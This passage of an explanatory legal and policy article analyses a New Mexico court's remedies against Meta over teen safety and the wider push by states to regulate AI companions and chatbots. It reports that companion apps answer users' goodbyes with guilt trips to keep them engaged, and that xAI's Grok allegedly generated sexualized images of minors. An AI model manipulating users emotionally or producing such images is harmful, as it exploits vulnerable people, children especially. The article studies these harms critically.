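| Prominent warnings about risks | Granted in part, as safety screens and an educational campaign |
| No end-to-end encryption for minors | Instagram must stay unencrypted; refused for Facebook and WhatsApp |
| No autoplay or infinite scroll | Refused |
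| Changes to recommendation algorithms | Refused |
| Independent monitor | Refused; Meta must report to the court twice a year |

The table makes Torrez's win look somewhat larger than it was, because Meta had proposed many of these measures or already adopted them. Biedscheid wrote that on addictive features he was "in large measure, adopting Meta's proposals." He also credited the company with significant improvements during the lawsuit, and barred it from weakening them for five years without the state's agreement or his permission. That restriction has some value, since a company under less pressure might quietly drop the improvements.

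The cap of 90 hours a month is loose, since it allows an average of three hours a day in a 30-day month. Most teenagers on Facebook would probably never be affected by the cap, but it would restrict the heaviest users. Among New Mexico's teenagers, the top 1% of Facebook users spend at least 290 minutes a day on it, or about 145 hours a month, so they would have to cut back by more than a third. Because the cap is monthly, a teenager could also use the apps for six hours a day for 15 days before reaching it.

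Biedscheid found no New Mexico case in which a court had created a fund to abate a nuisance, so for this one he relied on the California lead-paint case and a 2025 federal appeals decision applying West Virginia law. Nearly three-quarters of the money, $420 million, is for treatment, and $90 million is for screening and assessment. Dana Weiner, the state's expert on child welfare systems, had proposed 15 years of spending, but Biedscheid thought a program that long would treat harms that do not yet exist. He also refused to make Meta pay for new hospitals or clinics, and he reduced the total again because other social media companies share the blame. He did not give the market share he used for Meta, so the final figure is hard to check.

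### Why he refused the rest

The main obstacle to strict age checks was the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). It bars online services from knowingly collecting personal information from children under 13 without notifying their parents and getting consent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, defines collection to include asking a child for data and passively tracking a child online. A company that tries to find out whether a user is under 13 therefore risks violating the act. The act also makes it harder for Meta to train software to recognize these children, because the most useful data would come from them.

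In early 2026 the FTC announced that it would not enforce COPPA in certain cases where a company collects data to determine a user's age. Biedscheid gave this little weight because the commission can change its policy, and he concluded that he could not order Meta to request children's data or track them, even to check their age. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with his order that Meta request proof of age from users whom its systems predict to be under 13, and mark their accounts for deletion if they don't verify their age within 30 days. Meta had proposed this measure itself, which may be why he saw no conflict.

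COPPA does not explain the judge's caution about older teenagers. He moved partway toward Torrez's position on users under 18. When Meta believes that a user is under 18 but cannot estimate a precise age, it must treat the user as a minor until the user proves otherwise. He declined to order stricter checks at sign-up because they would bind only Meta. The company had complained of being singled out among hundreds of apps that teenagers use, according to Good Morning America, and the judge agreed that one company should not bear the burden alone. He predicted that young users would move to other platforms.

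The judge also refused to restrict autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendation algorithms, partly because of the same concern. He also worried about Section 230 and the First Amendment, because these features determine how people see posts. A 2026 warning from the US Surgeon General, however, had recommended that technology companies eliminate them. Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was disappointed by the decision and told Huamani and Schuettler that these features play a very important role in problematic use.

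Biedscheid did not apply the fairness argument consistently. The 90-hour cap also applies only to Meta, and a teenager who reaches it can open TikTok. The difference may be one of degree, since a check at sign-up affects every new user while the cap affects only the heaviest users. But he held that shared blame is no defense to liability, which makes it an awkward reason to leave in place features he found harmful.

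The vagueness of the state's demands was a better reason. Meta had called many of the state's terms "hopelessly vague," according to MediaPost's *Meta Warns It May Exit New Mexico*, and Biedscheid said much the same about the algorithm demands. Arvind Narayanan, the state's expert on algorithms, had testified that Meta could give more weight to safety, aim for educational goals, or ask users more often what they value. These suggestions are sensible, but a court cannot easily tell whether a company has complied. The judge compared the state's request to putting a factory into receivership to reduce its pollution.

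He refused the monitor on similar grounds. A pollution monitor measures what comes out of the chimney against a fixed limit, but the monitor the state proposed, as he saw it, would be like one who chose which pollutants to measure, set the limits, and perhaps told the factory to make something else. He said he might still appoint a monitor later if the parties kept returning to court over the same requirement. Torrez's concern about changing technology remains, because a fixed list of rules can go out of date well within five years.

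Biedscheid relied on disclosure for the features he left unchanged. Meta must show minors a banner linking to safety information at least once a week, and show new users under 18 an information screen every day for their first 30 days. The state can review and edit both. Disclosure is a weak substitute for changing the features, since a teenager who cannot stop scrolling can quickly dismiss a banner.

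### Would adults keep their privacy?

In Techdirt's *New Mexico Judge Appoints Himself Meta's New Product Manager* (2026), Masnick objects that the order's limits on children's hours mean verifying the age of every user, that its warnings are compelled speech, and that judges do not understand the tradeoffs in designing such products. He somewhat overstates the point about verification, because the order relies heavily on age estimates and does not require documents from everyone. But he is right that Meta has to sort every user, adults included, to find the minors.

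To estimate people's ages from their behavior, companies have to analyze what they post and whom they know. If companies check documents instead, they have to collect records that somebody could steal or misuse. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, told Huamani and Schuettler that checking ages well while protecting privacy is possible but hard.

Torrez calls encrypted messages a primary channel through which groomers escalate their targeting of children. Evidence at the first trial gave him some support. It showed that Meta employees had calculated that encrypting Facebook Messenger by default would affect the company's ability to detect and report about 7.5 million cases of child sexual abuse material, Fortune reports. But if a company can read a teenager's messages, hackers could steal them or a government could force the company to hand them over. Ackerman acknowledged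 the privacy concerns in court but said that for minors the risks of encryption "far outweigh" them.

Biedscheid was less sure. He exempted WhatsApp because it does not recommend strangers or posts, and he thought the benefits of its encryption outweighed the risk to adolescents. He did not order changes to Facebook's encryption because few of the state's adolescents use it and because encryption may benefit people in other markets. The second reason is odd, since his order applies only to New Mexico accounts.

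When Hendrix raised the privacy criticism, Torrez said he had no objection to two consenting adults having an encrypted conversation, but he objects to a 50-year-old man having one with a 12-year-old girl. He therefore considers the choice between free expression and safety a "false choice." He has a good case in principle, because the law already treats children and adults differently in many ways without abolishing adults' rights.

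The reply is incomplete because a service that encrypts adults' conversations but not children's has to decide which users are adults, and it will make mistakes. In the earlier example, 51,500 adults would lose encryption until they proved their age, while 9,800 teenagers would keep it, including in conversations with anyone grooming them. Torrez admits that companies would have to link encryption to the results of age verification, so adults would keep their privacy only if Meta classified them as adults.

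How much privacy adults lose depends on how the platform checks their age. Someone who has posted about work and grandchildren for 15 years would probably never have to show proof of age. The burden would fall on people with new accounts or little history, some of whom have good reasons not to give a company their identity documents. Torrez's distinction between adults and children therefore greatly reduces the loss of privacy but does not eliminate it.

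The outcome on Instagram is harder to reconcile with Torrez's reply. Meta had already stopped offering end-to-end encryption there, and Biedscheid ordered that it stay off for five years. The order goes further than Torrez requested. It makes no exception for adults, so two consenting adults in New Mexico cannot have the encrypted Instagram conversation that he said he did not mind.

### After the ruling

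In a statement quoted by Hendrix, Torrez called the judgment "another landmark victory," although it left in place several features he had asked the judge to remove. According to the Associated Press, he considered its most important parts to be better handling of child sexual abuse reports, limits on chatbots, and the cap on hours. They did not include age verification, which he had called the key in April.

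The orders on abuse reports have had less attention than the cap but may do more good. Meta often sends suspected abuse material to a national clearinghouse without any employee having looked at it, and police in New Mexico then need a warrant to open the report. Jonathan Talley, who commands the state's unit on internet crimes against children, testified that this applied to about 75% of Meta's reports, a higher rate than for any other platform, and that most of the company's reports were "junk tips." Biedscheid ordered a human to review every report of new material involving New Mexico users before Meta sends it. This requires no age check or change to anyone's feed, and it should save investigators a lot of time.

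The judge's target for finding such material is much weaker. The state had proposed a 99% standard for detecting new abuse images, though Ackerman said a monitor could lower it if Meta had done all it reasonably could. The judge instead required the detection rate to improve by at least 5% over five years. If that means 5% of the starting rate, a company that now catches 60% of new images would have to catch only 63%.

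Torrez has since been working with lawmakers on two bills to strengthen consumer protection, according to *New Mexico's attorney general reportedly pushes new social media safety laws* (Gioino, August 17, 2026). A state law on age verification could bind every platform, which would answer the judge's objection about fairness, though COPPA would still apply. Texas has a law requiring app stores to verify ages, an approach that Biedscheid said was outside his power. A federal appeals court has let the Texas law take effect while the state appeals a ruling against it, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Unblocks Texas App Age-Check Law During Appeal*.

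Meta has been under little time pressure to comply. The order sets few deadlines, and its five-year period pauses during an appeal if the company posts a bond. Otherwise, Meta's first progress report is due on December 31, 2026.

Torrez considers the August settlement between Meta and most other states weaker than New Mexico's result, Fortune (2026) reports, but it looks stronger on several points. It includes a default limit of two hours a day, a block on use between midnight and 6 a.m., stronger age verification, and an independent auditor for five years. New Mexico's cap is looser but mandatory, while the settlement's default can be changed. Biedscheid's order silences notifications at night but doesn't block the apps.

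New Mexico may get the settlement's protections anyway, though Meta has promised them only to the participating states and territories. Searchlight New Mexico quotes a defender of the state's decision to proceed alone who expects Meta to extend the protections there because excluding one state would be difficult. Ormerod thinks Meta could identify New Mexico users reasonably well from their IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices' internet connections. If so, Meta could limit Biedscheid's changes to New Mexico and withhold the settlement's changes from the state.

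## AI companions and the states' power to regulate them

Biedscheid's order also limits what Meta's chatbots may do, although chatbots played only a small part in the trial. Torrez raised them early, saying in August 2025 that Meta's "lax policies, algorithms, and AI chatbots" had made it a marketplace for predators, Axios reported. The following April, he told Hendrix that the evidence on chatbots had been "very limited" and "a little bit tangential." He is more worried about AI companions, which are chatbots presented as a friend, romantic partner, counselor or similar figure.

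Torrez expects AI companions to follow the same course as social media. He says companies market them to children, and a child whose mind is still developing forms an unhealthy attachment to software that poses as a psychologist or a girlfriend. He doesn't trust the companies to set their own limits. Social media companies were allowed to do so, he told Hendrix, and he doubts many people are satisfied with the result. He wants the states to step in before the technology advances again. His suit against Meta came late, about 17 years after Facebook opened to the general public.

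The history of Character.AI, one of the best-known makers of companions, supports the claim about self-policing, although that claim is an inference from one industry to another and AI companies could turn out to behave better. Some of its characters presented themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company restricted minors' access to some features only after a wrongful-death lawsuit and investigations by several states, and it later went bankrupt. In October 2026 a coalition of 40 attorneys general warned that a buyer could reverse these voluntary restrictions and that children's private conversations were among the data that might be transferred.

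### From fake images to chatbots

Torrez's earlier concern about AI was sexual imagery. In 2023 New Mexico co-sponsored a letter in which the attorneys general of 54 states and territories asked Congress to set up a commission on AI and child exploitation. Cibola Citizen's *Attorney General Raúl Torrez Urges Congress to Study AI* describes three kinds of image that worried them:

- pictures that put a real child who was never abused into a scene of abuse;
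- new pictures of a real child whom someone did abuse; and
- pictures of children who do not exist.

Sexual images of children who do not exist raise the hardest legal question. The First Amendment does not protect sexual abuse images of real children, but in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on images that only appeared to show minors. A state that wants to punish images of invented children generally has to prove that they are obscene, which takes more work than prosecuting images of real children.

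In New Mexico, Torrez's bill on deepfakes and other synthetic content stalled because, he told Hendrix, it "didn't get a message from this governor." The bill was probably the Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act, which he announced with a state representative, according to State AG Report's *AGs Step Up AI Accountability*. In even-numbered years the legislature meets for only 30 days and takes up little beyond the budget unless the governor sends a message adding a subject. The session that opens in January 2027 will be longer and won't have that restriction, and the state will have a new governor. Torrez also plans to try again to pass a data-privacy bill he has pursued for a couple of years.

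Torrez's office is investigating several chatbot platforms over how they engage with teenagers, according to MLex's *AI chatbots under investigation in New Mexico, state AG says*. He hasn't named them, and the investigations don't appear to have led to a lawsuit over companions yet. The Federal Trade Commission has its own inquiry into seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, as Duffy reported in *FTC investigating AI ‘companion’ chatbots amid growing concern about harm to kids*.

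### The order on Meta's chatbots

Biedscheid gave chatbots three paragraphs of analysis. An expert on online exploitation, Brian Levine, had testified that adults and adolescents could use Meta's chatbots to create sexualized interactions, and had described the dangers to minors. The First Judicial District Court judgment imposes two rules in New Mexico:

- Meta must prevent users under 18 from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its chatbots.
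- Meta must prevent adults from using a chatbot in a way that "simulates or discusses" a sexualized or romantic interaction with someone under 18.

The judge's reason was that Meta's case was inconsistent. The company had spent much of both trials explaining how hard adolescents work to get around its age checks and safety tools, but it expressed "exasperated surprise" that people were not using its chatbots as instructed. Biedscheid concluded that Meta should have expected malicious and mischievous use. His reasoning also matters for other chatbot companies, because they will often respond to accusations of harm by saying that the user broke the rules.

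The rule for minors does not address most of what worries Torrez. A chatbot may still pose as a 14-year-old's best friend or therapist, as long as it doesn't flirt. The rule for adults is broader than it needs to be. Read literally, "discusses" covers a survivor describing childhood abuse, a parent asking for advice about a daughter's boyfriend, and a student writing about *Romeo and Juliet*. Biedscheid presumably did not mean to include these, but Meta must program its chatbots to follow the text, and the easiest way to comply is to refuse the whole subject. Biedscheid declined to restrict autoplay partly out of concern for the First Amendment, yet his discussion of chatbots does not mention the amendment.

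### Are companions bad for teenagers?

The nonprofit Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) and found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. About a third had used companions for social interaction or relationships. Most users still spent more time with real friends than with companions. The survey supports Torrez's claim that children are using these products in large numbers, but it can't establish how the products affect them.

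Experiments on the effects of AI companions have mostly studied adults, and their results are mixed. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person. In a longer trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to different versions of ChatGPT for four weeks. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonelier people may simply have used it more. The same problem weakened New Mexico's survey evidence on social media.

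The best evidence for Torrez's analogy concerns how companion apps are designed. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps. In roughly 40% of cases, the app answered a goodbye with a guilt trip, a hint that the user would miss something, or a similar tactic. In experiments with adults, the strongest of these tactics produced up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye. Like infinite scroll, these tactics make it hard to leave, and they may be more effective.

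Ward's figure of one child in ten is for social media. Nobody has yet produced a similar estimate for AI companions, so a public nuisance claim against a companion company would be hard to prove today. A deception claim does not need such an estimate, and it is more promising if a company tells parents that its companion is safe for teenagers while its own staff warn that it is not.

### Is a chatbot's output speech?

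Section 230 should be less of an obstacle for Torrez here than it was with Meta, because a companion's replies come from the company's own model and not from other users. The statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating content as a provider of that content. The company that built the model would very likely qualify, even if it argued that the user's prompts make the user the author.

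The First Amendment is a bigger problem. Against Meta, Torrez could point to notifications and friend suggestions, which are at least partly separate from what people post. With an AI companion, the words are most of the product. Masnick's thought experiment about an Instagram full of drying paint is much more persuasive when applied to companions, because few teenagers would become attached to a chatbot that talked only about paint.

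Courts have barely begun to deal with this. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother blamed Character.AI for the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its characters. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the character's output. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal district judge in Orlando, let most of the case go ahead and wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She thought the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She also treated the app as a product to the extent that the mother's claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed.

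The decision helps Torrez but resolves little. Conway postponed the question, and she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

A higher court might well disagree with Conway. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court held that video games are speech and that California could not ban the sale of violent ones to minors. The state had relied on psychological studies, which the court dismissed as showing correlation at best. An AI companion uses words at least as much as a video game does, and the evidence against it is no stronger so far. The obvious difference is that people wrote the game's script, while nobody at Character.AI chose the particular sentences its characters sent to a child. Conway left open whether that difference matters.

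A state's power to regulate a chatbot probably depends on what the chatbot is doing. States have long been able to keep sexual material from minors even when adults have a right to it, and in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. Biedscheid's ban on sexualized chats with minors therefore looks fairly safe. His ban on chats that are only romantic is more doubtful, and a general ban on chatbots befriending teenagers would be even more doubtful.

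Torrez would have a strong case against a chatbot that claims to be a psychologist, because a false claim to professional training is a familiar kind of deception. *Compere*, the 1940 New Mexico case that Biedscheid used to extend nuisance law to Instagram, concerned an unskilled man who treated "all manner of ills, physical or mental," which fits a fake therapist much better than a photo-sharing app. The state would still have to show that the company knew the claim was false, and a company can say that its model claimed the license without the company having written those words. This defense is weaker if users have complained or if the company itself lists the character as a therapist.

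### The lawsuits so far

In the autumn of 2026 several states took AI companies to court under theories close to Torrez's.

| Date filed | State | Main defendant | What the state alleges |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | Arizona | OpenAI | It deceived residents about ChatGPT's safety |
| October 23 | Texas | OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children |
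| November 16 | California | OpenAI | Deceptive safety claims and a public nuisance |
| November 23 | Virginia and Oregon | Elon Musk's companies | They launched the chatbot Grok without proper safeguards |
| December 1 | New Mexico | Musk and his AI company, xAI | Grok made sexual images of real adults and children |

The Arizona suit, announced in the Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, resembles the first half of the Meta case because it depends on what the company told the public. Texas also relies on consumer-protection law, but it challenges the chatbot's advice as well, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. That brings the Texas case closer to regulating speech, because a court would have to decide that particular answers were bad. California combines deception with nuisance,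 as Torrez did, and also accuses OpenAI of developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). By mid-October, eight states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effect on children, seeking penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

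The Texas case also illustrates a risk in Torrez's approach. A broad statute lets one elected official choose whom to sue, and a company has no easy way to challenge that choice. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, notes that OpenAI is a top competitor of Musk, who was helping to fund the Texas attorney general's campaign for the US Senate. That connection doesn't make the suit wrong, and other states without one made similar claims.

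Torrez's own AI lawsuit concerns images, not companionship. Willis (2026) reports in *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children* that his office filed an 83-page complaint in Santa Fe. It alleges that Grok generated dozens of sexualized images of New Mexicans, some of them minors, after employees, testers and users had warned the company. The state also says that the defendants advertised Grok's ability to make "spicy" content, failed to enforce age verification, and trained the system on children's photos from X, Musk's social network, according to The Express Tribune's *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026). The state seeks a permanent injunction, the companies' profits from the conduct, and civil penalties. Bot Mutiny reports in *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) that the state also wants the court to abate a public nuisance,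 and says it had found no answer from the defendants as of December 3.

This case is easier than the one against Meta on Section 230 and the First Amendment, because Grok made the pictures itself and sexual abuse images of identifiable children have little claim to protection. Deception may be harder to prove than in the Meta case. Meta promised safety and hid its doubts, while a company that openly advertises "spicy" content has concealed less. The state will probably rely on what the company did not tell users, such as its use of their photos in training, and perhaps on Musk's statement in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok.

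The penalties could also be small. At $5,000 per image, 100 images would cost $500,000, which is trivial for Musk's companies. To reach a sum like the $375 million in the child-safety case, the state would have to count the New Mexicans the company misled, as the jury did in that case.

The companies will likely blame users for misusing their products. Rankin (2026) reports in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* that Musk's AI business responded to the Virginia and Oregon suits by blaming "bad actors" for misusing the image tool and saying it had promptly tightened its protections. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, argues that the company deliberately kept safeguards weak to win users for a lagging product. Biedscheid rejected a similar excuse from Meta when he found misuse of its chatbots foreseeable. New Mexico filed the Grok case in his court, though another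 judge there would not have to follow his finding.

### One national rule or fifty

Torrez says he would rather have "some real leadership in Congress" than leave AI to the states, but he has opposed a bill that would set national rules. In 2026 he and 42 other attorneys general signed a letter against the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act. They warned that it would broadly preempt, or displace, state laws on online harms to minors, including harms from AI chatbots, according to Cibola Citizen's *Attorney General Raúl Torrez Opposes KIDS Act, Pushes for Stronger Online Protections*. The coalition prefers the Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to act in minors' best interests and would let states enforce stronger protections.

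The two positions are consistent if Torrez wants Congress to set a minimum rather than a maximum. He also has reason to fear preemption more than most attorneys general. His cases rest on a consumer law from 1967 and a nuisance statute from 1963, neither of which mentions AI. A federal law that displaced only state "AI laws" might not affect those statutes, but one that displaced any state law dealing with online harm to minors could end his cases against chatbots before they reached a jury.

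President Trump made the opposing case in a December 2025 executive order. He argued that 50 different sets of rules make compliance hard, especially for start-ups, that some states push developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that state laws reach beyond state borders. He ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and called for a bill to preempt them. xAI made a similar complaint about bias in April 2026, when it sued Colorado's attorney general. It said Colorado's AI law would embed "the State's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems," according to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* (2026).

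The complaint about conflicting rules has some force, and Torrez's own success supports it. Meta now has one set of night-time rules for teenagers in New Mexico and another in most other states. A company of Meta's size can manage both, but a small developer would struggle with 50 states' rules on how a model must behave, because it can't sensibly train a separate model for each. So the argument for one national rule is strongest for laws about how companies build models and weakest for age limits, warnings and honest advertising, which are most of what Torrez wants for companions.

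The president's order is also less of a threat to Torrez's plans than he suggests. It says that the proposed federal bill should not preempt state laws on child safety. That exception might protect rules on AI companions for minors, but his bill on synthetic content would be more vulnerable to preemption. An executive order also cannot cancel a state law by itself. Congress could, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Torrez points out that resistance to such limits comes from both parties, citing Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis.

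Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced. New Mexico's legislature convenes later that month. In April, Torrez said the White House had not yet pressured his state over AI, partly, he thought, because New Mexico had not passed any AI legislation. Once it does, he expects pressure from the White House and the arrival of the industry's lobbyists and lawyers.
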